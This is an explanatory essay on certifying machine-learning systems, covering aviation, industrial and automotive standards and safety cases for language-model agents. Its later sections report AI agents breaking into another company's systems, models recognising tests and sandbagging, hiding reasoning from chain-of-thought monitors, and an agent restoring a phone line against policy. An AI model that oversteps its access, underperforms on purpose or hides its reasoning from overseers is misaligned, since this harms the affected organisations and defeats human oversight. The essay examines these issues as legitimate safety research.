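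EASA also grades AI systems by how much authority they have, using four levels described in a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities (EASA, 2026). A Level 0 system processes information without direct contact with its user, and a Level 1 system assists a person. A Level 2 system acts under human oversight, and a Level 3 system acts with little or no real-time human intervention. If EASA regulated cars, emergency braking with an attentive driver would probably be Level 2, and a driverless car would be Level 3. These levels are separate from the design assurance levels.

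### EASA's proposed rules

EASA can apply the concept paper to a particular project through a document called a Certification Review Item. The paper is not law, however, and EASA describes it as neither definitive nor detailed guidance.

The European Union's AI Act requires EASA to bring the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into aviation rules. EASA published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, and describes it as a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that should maintain the current level of safety. The proposal covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them. A second proposal will connect the specifications to the existing rules for each area of aviation.

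In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says that its proposal initially limits how critical an AI system may be. The proposal also prohibits safety-related systems from learning while in service. Developers may retrain a network offline and install the new version through a documented change process, so the evidence at least applies to the version in use. The public comment period closed in March 2026, and AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September that the agency had not yet responded.

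On 3 June 2026, EASA also published Proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper for comment until 12 August. EASA (2026) says the proposal extends the guidance to Level 3 systems and to two more techniques: reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicitly stated knowledge.

Issue 3 may also relax the link between harm and assurance. According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned blog post about the opening chapters, a system shown to make flying safer overall could qualify for an assurance level one step lower, except where failures would be most catastrophic. This has some merit, because strict rules can keep a useful safety system out of aircraft. But developers would have to demonstrate the benefit with much the same tests whose adequacy is in question, and if those tests were misleading, a network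 would get less scrutiny than it needed.

### The joint standard, ED-324/ARP6983

Manufacturers would prefer a single standard that EASA and the FAA both accept, as they do DO-178C. EUROCAE, a European aviation standards body, and its American counterpart, SAE International, have had a joint committee writing one for machine learning since 2019. The European edition is ED-324 and the American edition is ARP6983. EUROCAE (2026) calls it the first international standard for developing and certifying aeronautical products that use AI.

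The standard is still unpublished. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the committee's slides for an FAA meeting, gave a target date of June 2026 and reported about 1,800 comments from the first ballot. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists ED-324 as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026, and a supporting document on use cases is due in June 2027.

The first issue of the standard will cover only networks trained on labelled examples before deployment, at Level C or below. If the hazard analysis assigns a higher level, developers cannot use the standard. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee, which includes regulators, has not agreed on any guidance for Levels A and B. A second issue is to add techniques such as reinforcement learning.

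The committee's slides describe a deployed model as software that is "either correct and qualified" or "incorrect and not qualified". They also equate safety in machine learning with meeting performance thresholds and accepting some error, so a model that performs well enough counts as correct even though some of its outputs are wrong. This resembles Burton's weaker contract, which tolerates a limited share of mispredictions. The standard thus solves the problem of the missing specification by making the requirement statistical, but somebody still has to justify the threshold.

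### The Collins cruise-level network

EASA wrote general guidance first, while the FAA chose to learn from individual applications. In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety, the FAA favours starting with low-criticality functions and with "learned" systems, which stay fixed in service, rather than "learning" systems, which keep changing.

One of the first applications came from the avionics company Collins Aerospace. Its Recommended Cruise Level function suggests an efficient altitude to the pilots, who are free to ignore it. A conventional algorithm can calculate this altitude but requires a lot of computation, so Collins trained a compact neural network to replace it. Collins and the FAA deliberately chose a function at Level D, the lowest level for which DO-178C has any objectives.

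Collins used the FAA's issue paper process, in which the agency and an applicant settle how a novel design can comply with existing rules. The company first submitted a white paper with three kinds of evidence:

- a description of the network's structure, its intended use and its operating domain;
- an account of the training data, how the team collected and selected them, and the training procedure, including tools and settings;
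- test results showing that the trained network met its requirements for accuracy and reliability.

The FAA and Collins then agreed on a method of compliance and recorded it in an approved issue paper. The method applies to several technical standard orders, the FAA's minimum standards for particular kinds of equipment. The network must still meet the usual assurance requirements, even though it is only a component. The agreement establishes what evidence will count toward compliance but does not approve a finished product.

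Bezzecchi and colleagues see the case as proof that existing processes can handle machine learning. Cofer works for Collins, and their paper does not give the network's size or error rates, so outsiders cannot judge how demanding the tests were.

The case also lacks most of the difficulties of certifying a pedestrian detector. The original algorithm is a complete specification, because engineers can run it on any input and compare its output with the network's. DO-178C requires neither structural coverage nor traces from low-level requirements to code at Level D, so the difficulty of providing them for a network hardly matters. The issue paper is a useful precedent for networks that imitate known computations, but it gives little indication of how the FAA would treat one that interprets camera images.

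### What the FAA wants to measure

In meetings with industry, the FAA has described six characteristics of a trained model. Applicants would set requirements for each and show that the deployed system meets them. Bezzecchi and colleagues list the characteristics as follows. The last column shows how each applies to the network that imitates the stopping-distance formula.

| Characteristic | Meaning | Example |
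|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely outputs agree with the expected outputs in the data | At most 0.04 metres off at every sampled speed |
| Behaviour | What the model does inside and outside its operating domain | Its output at 10 m/s, and at the impossible speed of −5 m/s |
| Expected error | A statistical measure of the error in use | An average error of 0.01 metres on new speeds |
| Level of confidence | A quantitative statistical assessment of how good the output is | 95 percent confidence in the expected error |
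| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when the input changes slightly | At most 3 metres for each change of 1 m/s |
| Data completeness | Whether the data cover all valid inputs | A sample every 0.02 m/s from 0 to 16.7 m/s |

For such a simple network, three of these characteristics are enough for a proof. No speed is more than 0.01 m/s from a sample. The correct stopping distance changes by at most 2.73 metres for each change of 1 m/s, and the network's output by at most 3 metres. At any speed in the range,

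```
error  ≤  error at the nearest sample  +  (3 + 2.73) × 0.01
       ≤  0.04 + 0.057  ≈  0.097 metres
```

This is within the required 0.1 metres, and the engineers need only 836 samples. They must also establish the sensitivity limit over the whole range, which a verifier can do for a small network. With five inputs sampled as finely, they would need about 4 × 10¹⁴ samples. A camera image has 1.8 million input values, so developers of a network that processes such images can only sample the operating domain and draw statistical conclusions.

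The "level of confidence" could mean either a confidence value for each output or the statistical confidence that the measured error rate is accurate, as in the rule of three. Neither is the same as assurance confidence. The second reading fits the cruise-level network better, since a numerical output such as an altitude does not come with a confidence value.

### Process or finished model?

The FAA has objected that ED-324 emphasises the development process over evaluation of the deployed model. Yet the agency has relied for years on DO-178C, and most of that standard's objectives also concern development work rather than measured reliability.

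The objection is well founded, because long experience with conventional aircraft software gives some reason to believe that disciplined development leads to few dangerous faults, and nobody has comparable experience with neural networks. A team could document every image and every training run and still produce a poor detector.

A measured error rate is only as reliable as the test data, and developers need process records to know what those data represent. Suppose a network detects all 3,000 pedestrians in a test, but the team recorded every drive in July. The result is then little evidence that the network can detect people in winter coats, and an assessor could learn this from the records but not from the score.

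EASA and the FAA differ more in emphasis than in substance. EASA asks for generalisation bounds and independent tests, and the FAA asked Collins about its training data. For a finished network, measurements should carry more weight than process evidence, because no one has shown how closely compliance with the new process objectives predicts reliability. Assessors still need the process evidence to interpret the measurements. If the agencies fail to agree, Bezzecchi and colleagues expect that manufacturers will have to certify the same network twice, at a cost that could keep machine learning out of aircraft.

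### Industrial machinery

Until recently, IEC 61508, the general safety standard for industry, gave developers of learned components little guidance. Its 2010 edition lists artificial intelligence as a technique for correcting faults and advises against it at SIL 2 and above.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from January 2024, is more specific. It sorts AI technology into three classes:

- Class I technology can meet existing functional safety standards.
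- Class II technology cannot fully meet them, but developers can identify additional methods, such as extra verification, that reduce the risk enough.
- For Class III technology, nobody knows a sufficient set of such methods.

The report separately grades how a system uses the technology, from making automatic decisions within a safety function to having no influence on safety. The stopping-distance network is a good candidate for Class II because a proof over the whole speed range can make up for its untraceable weights. The camera network is harder to place because its class depends on its job as well as on the technology. If a guard handles most of its errors and the network has to reduce the risk only tenfold, tests might be enough for Class II. If the network has to reduce the risk by a factor of 10,000, it probably belongs in Class III.

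A technical report contains no requirements for developers to meet, so ISO and IEC have been developing a technical specification, TS 22440, to provide some. It has separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples, and was still in draft in 2025.

### Cars

ISO 21448, the 2022 standard for dangers that arise without a malfunction, sorts driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. A pedestrian in a dark coat at dusk is a known hazard, while the woman with the large umbrella is an unknown one until somebody thinks of that case or the car encounters it. Developers have to reduce the risk from known hazards, search for unknown ones, and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. They also set validation targets, such as a distance the car must drive without a certain kind of error.

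ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies these ideas to AI in road vehicles. Developers derive the network's safety requirements from the vehicle's, specify and check the data, analyse the causes of errors, and write a safety argument that they maintain after release. Much of this resembles AMLAS. The document sets no general limit on error rates, and it does not exclude learned components from the highest automotive integrity level, ASIL D.

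Both documents are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. UN vehicle regulations are binding in the countries that apply them, including Japan and the members of the European Union. In those countries, an authority has to approve a vehicle type before the manufacturer can sell it. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, was the first to cover cars that drive themselves for part of a journey. It applies to systems that keep a car in its lane on motorway-type roads, at first up to 60 km/h and later up to 130 km/h. Authorities test the car and audit the manufacturer's safety documentation. The UN's vehicle forum has since drafted a general regulation for automated driving systems and scheduled a vote for June 2026. The draft combines an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, a safety case, physical tests and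 monitoring in service. It does not prescribe how developers should build or verify a neural network.

| Document | What it demands | Highest permitted criticality | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 2 | Learning assurance, explainability, human oversight | Level C | Guidance that EASA can apply to a project |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 | General specifications for trustworthy AI | Limited at first | Proposed rules |
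| ED-324/ARP6983 | A controlled process for data, training and integration | Level C | Unpublished draft |
| FAA issue paper for Collins | Evidence about one network's design, data and performance | Level D in this case | Agreement on how to comply with existing rules |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Nothing; it classifies technology and uses | None set | Informative report |
| ISO 21448 | A search for hazards without malfunctions, and an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable | None set | Voluntary standard |
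| ISO/PAS 8800 | Requirements, data checks and a safety argument for AI components | None set | Voluntary specification |
| UN Regulation 157 | Tests and an audit of the manufacturer's safety documentation | None set, but limits on speed and road type | Binding where countries apply it |
| UN draft on automated driving | Safety management, safety case, tests and monitoring | None set | Binding where countries apply it, once in force |

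If EASA judged the running example's camera network by aviation's categories, a missed pedestrian would count as at least hazardous because it could kill someone. The network would then need at least Level B, so EASA would not consider it. On the road, UN Regulation 152 on emergency braking applies. In its pedestrian test, a dummy crosses the car's path at walking pace. The car must avoid the dummy at low speeds and slow down enough at higher speeds, but up to 10 percent of the pedestrian test runs may fail. An authority can approve the car without asking whether the detector is a neural network.

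A few dozen test runs provide almost no evidence about rare misses. The regulation can be this lenient because a driver is supposed to be in control. If the system misses a pedestrian, the driver is no worse off than in a car without it, unless the driver has come to rely on it. A driverless car has no such backup, so the newer UN draft also requires a safety case and monitoring after approval.

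## Safety arguments for language models and agents

Emergency braking is a bounded task, so a regulator can stage it with a dummy on a test track. A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text, and it has no such bounded task because people use the same model to draft contracts, answer medical questions and write software. An agent is a system in which a language model also acts, for example by running commands or changing records in a database.

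When a language-model agent handles customer service for a phone company, customers can type anything, so its developers cannot list all the conditions in which it will operate. Its output may be a long reply that mixes true and false statements, or fifty actions that are individually harmless but harmful together. The model may also behave differently when a conversation looks like a test.

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that developers discover the capabilities of language models after training instead of specifying them beforehand. A company that builds on another company's model may also find that the supplier has updated it, so the old test results describe a version that is no longer in use.

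SimLingo, the driving system that follows instructions in ordinary language, is an intermediate case. A passenger can say anything to it, but because it only drives, Yu and colleagues could list nine driving situations, such as changing lanes and reversing, and argue that in each one SimLingo rejects dangerous instructions and accepts safe ones.

Developers of a general-purpose agent have trouble even saying what the system is. *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) explains that safety engineers begin by drawing a boundary around the system. If they draw it too tightly, nobody deals with some of the risks, and if they draw it too widely, they must answer for things they cannot control. For example, if an agent writes a program and starts it on someone else's computer, the developers must decide whether that program is part of the system.

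### Confidence in a text

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a softmax value for every token in its vocabulary, and multiplying the values of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole reply. This probability applies to the exact wording, so it can be much lower than the probability the model gives to the fact stated. Asked for the capital of Australia, a model might give "Canberra" a probability of 0.35, "It's Canberra" 0.3, "The capital is Canberra" 0.25 and "Sydney" 0.1. The most likely reply has a probability of only 0.35, although the three replies that correctly name Canberra have a total probability of 0.9.

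Developers can instead ask the model to state its confidence. But "I am 90 percent sure" is also generated text, and the model may have learned how confident people sound instead of how often such answers are right.

A third method is to ask the same question several times and count how many replies agree in meaning. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday and got three different dates, all wrong. Here the disagreement was a good warning of error. They also asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials the model answered 2 or 3, so at least five replies gave the same wrong number.

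None of these methods gives one useful number for a long text. If a report contains 50 statements and each independently has a 99 percent chance of being right, the whole report has only a 61 percent chance of being free of errors. The reader needs to know which statements are doubtful.

After the first stage of training, teaching a language model to give the kind of answer people want can make its token probabilities less reliable. OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report measured one model's calibration on multiple-choice questions before and after this further training. The expected calibration error rose from 0.007 to 0.074.

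Models' stated confidence has also been unreliable on hard questions. When *Humanity's Last Exam* was released in 2025, the models tested on it answered fewer than 15 percent of the questions correctly, with calibration errors above 70 percentage points. These results overstate the problem for everyday use, because the test's makers kept only questions that existing models got wrong. Newer models have since replaced those in both tests, and the figures may no longer hold, since calibration in image networks changed direction from one generation to the next.

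### Why models make confident mistakes

A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a language model presents as fact. Pretraining, the first stage of training, fits the model to a large collection of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that this stage leads to some hallucinations even if the text contains no errors. Their proof compares writing valid statements with the easier task of recognising them.

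Let *V* be the set of valid statements and *E* the set of plausible errors. The recognition task mixes valid statements, drawn from the source of the training text, with an equal number of random errors. To use the language model as a classifier, accept a statement if the model would write it with a probability above 1/|*E*|, and reject it otherwise. Then

```
model's error rate  ≥  2 · (classifier's error rate)  −  |V|/|E|  −  δ
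```

Here δ is the difference between the probability that the model writes an accepted statement and the probability that the source contains one. The bound follows in three steps.

1. Twice the classifier's error rate is the share of errors it accepts plus the share of valid statements it rejects.
2. The model writes each accepted error with a probability above 1/|*E*|, so the share of errors accepted is at most the probability that the model writes one of them.
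3. The share of valid statements rejected is at most δ plus the probability that the model writes a rejected statement. Rejected errors account for some of that probability. Rejected valid statements account for at most |*V*|/|*E*|, because each has a probability of at most 1/|*E*|.

Suppose a model has never seen a certain person's birthday and spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates, of which one is valid and 364 are errors. Each date has a probability of 1/365, just below the classifier's threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects them all and has an error rate of one half. With δ = 0, the bound puts the model's error rate at 99.7 percent or more. The actual rate is 364/365, which is also 99.7 percent.

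The result also gives a rule of thumb for facts without a pattern, such as birthdays. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong. This is because the share of facts seen once estimates how much of the source the training text missed.

The argument assumes that the training text is free of errors, that the facts are hard to learn (unlike spelling, for example), and that δ is small. Kalai and colleagues expect errors in the training text to make hallucination worse. Pretraining encourages a small δ, because if δ were large, the training algorithm could lower the loss by scaling the probabilities of all accepted statements up or down together. A model that answers "I don't know" to everything never hallucinates, but its δ is close to 1 and it is a very poor model of the text.

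The definition of an error also matters. *Innovation* (2026) notes that an earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Vempala, defines truth only by the source. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it writes a statement that is not in Wikipedia, even a true one. The 2025 version lets any set of statements count as errors.

The proof does not make hallucination inevitable, because a model can decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues blame the usual method of grading for the fact that models so seldom do. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess that has a 10 percent chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so guessing always beats abstaining. If a wrong answer costs *k* points, a guess with probability *p* of being right earns

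```
p − k·(1 − p),   which is positive only if   p > k/(k + 1)
```

If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses three and abstaining scores zero, a model should answer only when it is at least 75 percent sure. Kalai and colleagues want the main tests to stop penalizing abstention, because they think a few extra hallucination tests would not outweigh all the tests that penalize it.

OpenAI published results with the paper for two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, was right 24 percent of the time, wrong 75 percent of the time, and almost never abstained. GPT-5-thinking-mini was right 22 percent of the time, wrong 26 percent, and abstained on the rest. Ordinary grading, which counts only correct answers, ranks o4-mini higher, though it made nearly three times as many errors. Abstaining can therefore prevent many errors, but a comparison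 of two models cannot establish that grading caused the difference between them.

Abstaining is also less safe for an agent than for a model that only answers questions. If the phone company's agent suspends a line to repair it and then stops because it is unsure what to do next, the customer has no service. The agent needs a fallback, as a car does when it rejects an image it is unsure about.

### Inability, safeguards and trust

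Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that their developers use safety cases to explain why a model is safe enough to deploy in a given way. Developers can base such a case on three main arguments.

The simplest safety argument is that the model cannot cause the harm. Lee and colleagues describe a template for making this argument about cyberattacks. Developers give the model dangerous tasks in a controlled setting, try hard to help it succeed, and report that it fails. But if it fails 300 times in a row, its success rate could still be 1 percent by the rule of three, and at that rate an attacker who can try 1,000 times would expect ten successes. Someone may also find better tools or prompts after the tests.

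The argument that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous ability stops working once models become capable enough. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Singh reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* that OpenAI has since informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. OpenAI could not plausibly argue that those agents are unable to carry out a cyberattack.

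Developers then have to argue that safeguards prevent the harm. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires this argument before deployment for any model that reaches its "High" capability level. Safeguards include limits on who may use the model, isolation from other computers, and monitoring. The argument follows Bloomfield and Rushby's advice to rely on the learned component as little as possible. It needs evidence that the safeguards work against a capable opponent, which can come from tests in which people and models try to get past them.

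This approach is weakened because most of these safeguards have no complete specification either. A small program can check a proof or block a forbidden command, but nobody can write a formula for "harmful text". Developers therefore use several layers of safeguards, which may fail together. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes from the Hugging Face incident that developers should not rely on isolation alone. Singh reports that OpenAI later tightened its controls, and that in October the evaluators METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems.

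The third argument is that the model would behave well even if it had the chance to cause harm. In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to let Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, examine whether its models might covertly work against their developers. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims that Apollo will assess:

- Training did not reward subversion.
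- Demanding tests do not provoke it.
- Models have not attempted it during use inside OpenAI.
- People would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.

The second and third claims depend heavily on the fourth. If a model could conceal its reasoning, testers might miss subversion. Apollo plans to publish its conclusions and limitations, but OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence.

The kind of proof proposed in work on guaranteed safe AI would be stronger than any of these arguments, but its world model and definition of harm would have to cover everything a general-purpose agent might do.

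### Tests that the model recognises

All three arguments use test results, and a test is good evidence only if the model behaves in it as it would in use. Suppose a model recognises a share *r* of its tests and behaves well in all of those, whatever it would do otherwise. Then only the remaining tests provide any information. If the model passes all *n* tests, the rule of three becomes

```
rate of bad behaviour in use  ≤  3 / ( n·(1 − r) )
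```

After 3,000 tests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1 percent if the model recognises none of the tests. If it recognises 90 percent of them, the bound is 1 percent, as if there had been only 300 tests. Developers do not know what share of the tests the model recognises, and if it recognises all of them, running more tests does not lower the bound.

Models could already recognise tests fairly well in 2025. Needham and colleagues gave them records of conversations and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people and 0.5 for guessing. A model that can recognise a test when asked may not do so unprompted, and may not behave differently when it does. Even so, the result makes *r* = 0 a poor assumption.

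If a model recognizes that it is being tested, it might deliberately do badly on a dangerous task, which could weaken an inability argument in particular. This is called sandbagging, and OpenAI's 2025 framework lists it as an area for further research.

One defence is to read the model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working on a problem, for signs that it has detected the test. This works only if the text reflects what drives the model's behaviour. If developers penalise suspicious reasoning during training, the model may learn to leave it out without behaving any better. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable.

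Developers can also watch what the model does in real use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on one problem for a long time. The model had done well in earlier tests, but in limited use inside the company it failed in ways those tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from these failures and added monitoring before restoring some access. The earlier tests may simply have been too short, so the failures need not mean that the model had recognised it was being tested.

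### A safety case before training

In all the earlier examples, developers argue that a finished network is safe to use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, applies safety arguments to training itself. It says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally this would be a full safety case, but OpenAI calls that an aspiration and doubts that such a case can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

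卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, gives the main requirements:

- The documentation covers how training shapes the model's behaviour, how the developers isolate it, and how they monitor it.
- Another staff member writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in the argument, and the training team has to reply.
- Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case, and each can veto the run.
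- If nobody responds to a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.
- If a new finding might invalidate the case, such as a security hole, a plan for pausing all affected runs takes effect.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes guidelines under which developers should track whether models recognise when they are being tested, and should set thresholds for blocking a run. Automated graders should not see the chain of thought, so that training does not teach the model to disguise it. The guidelines do not cover deployment.

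A safety case is harder to make during training because the model keeps changing. Each day's training produces a version nobody has tested, so the case has to rest mainly on the safeguards. *Managing frontier AI risk*, a document from November, reports that OpenAI has introduced safety cases and that it depends more on isolation and monitoring during training, when it is less certain how a model will behave.

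The dissenting report is a sensible way to search for defeaters, but its author and the leaders with a veto all work for the company that wants the run to continue, so access for outside auditors matters. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (thezvi), the same blogger calls the list a good aspiration but doubts that meeting all of it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. One of his worries is that listing risks one by one misses any that nobody thought of.

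Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, makes the more basic objection that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. He considers a rule that a company must stop if outside auditors find its safety case unconvincing. He expects that auditors would have to rely on judgement while under great pressure to let development continue, and that companies would carry on as before with the auditors' approval. He also argues that a case about deployment ignores other dangers, such as theft of the model. He would prefer laws that slow development now, for example by restricting the use of recent models in AI research.

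Supporters could answer that the scheme is meant to stop a company when nobody can make a convincing case. This answer works only if the burden of proof lies with the company. Westover doubts that it would in practice, and the Nimrod case shows that people can approve a safety argument without testing it. His objection is strongest against a scheme in which developers choose the auditors or set the standard of proof. OpenAI's later proposal, as InfoCom reports it, would have companies demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass a capability threshold, but it leaves open who would enforce this. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes the debate about frontier safety cases as nascent.

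### What an agent's records can show

An agent leaves a record of every message and action, which gives an assessor more to examine than a single answer. OpenAI's guidelines call for storing these records so that nobody, including the agent, can alter them. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (Huang, 2026) examines how much such records can establish. It uses 456 published runs in which the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet handled customer service for a simulated phone company, attempting each of 114 tasks four times.

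Huang applied four checks in turn and counted the runs that at least one of them had flagged.

| Check added | Runs flagged so far |
|---|---|
| Did the agent achieve the required outcome? | 231 |
| Did it break any of 19 rules from the company's policy? | 391 |
| Did its own observations support what it did? | 401 |
| Did a monitor trained to predict bad outcomes raise an alarm? | 407 |

The agent broke at least one rule in 160 of the 225 runs that achieved the required outcome, so the outcome alone was a poor guide to how it had behaved. Not every violation was the agent's mistake, because a few of the rules depend on facts about the fault that it could not see. But in one successful run, the agent read that a customer's contract had ended and restored the phone line anyway, which the policy forbids.

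Rules about actions miss other failures. In one run, the agent read twice that a customer had used 8.7 of 15 gigabytes and said there was plenty left. It then charged two dollars for an extra gigabyte. The agent had followed the rule to check usage before selling more data, but acted against what it found.

Adding a monitor does not help much if it learned from the same incomplete labels. The monitor trained on outcomes detected 161 of the 231 failed runs but none of the 30 in which the agent restored a line after reading that the contract had ended. In general,

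```
P(violation)  ≤  P(bad outcome)  +  P(violation with a good outcome)
```

Measuring outcomes more precisely reduces uncertainty only about the first term.

When a program can check a rule, developers can enforce it instead of only measuring how often the agent breaks it. For example, they can add a gate that blocks any command to restore a line if the record shows that the contract has ended. The agent cannot break this rule as long as every such command passes through the gate. But a gate can only prevent actions, so it cannot make the agent run a diagnostic test after a repair. Developers also cannot tell from the old records what the agent would have done after a command was blocked.

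None of the checks flagged the remaining 49 runs. Huang stresses that this is not evidence that the agent complied in them, because each check looks for only one kind of failure. For example, a selection of true facts could mislead an agent, and all four checks might still pass.

Even for a rule that the agent never broke, the records support only a weak statistical claim. One rule allowed at most one tool call per message, and the agent followed it in all 456 runs. If the runs were independent, the upper bound on the violation rate would be 0.66 percent with 95 percent confidence. But the four attempts at each task resemble one another, so Huang counts 114 independent tasks, which raises the bound to 2.6 percent. This bound applies only to tasks like those in the benchmark and to this combination of model, prompt and tools.
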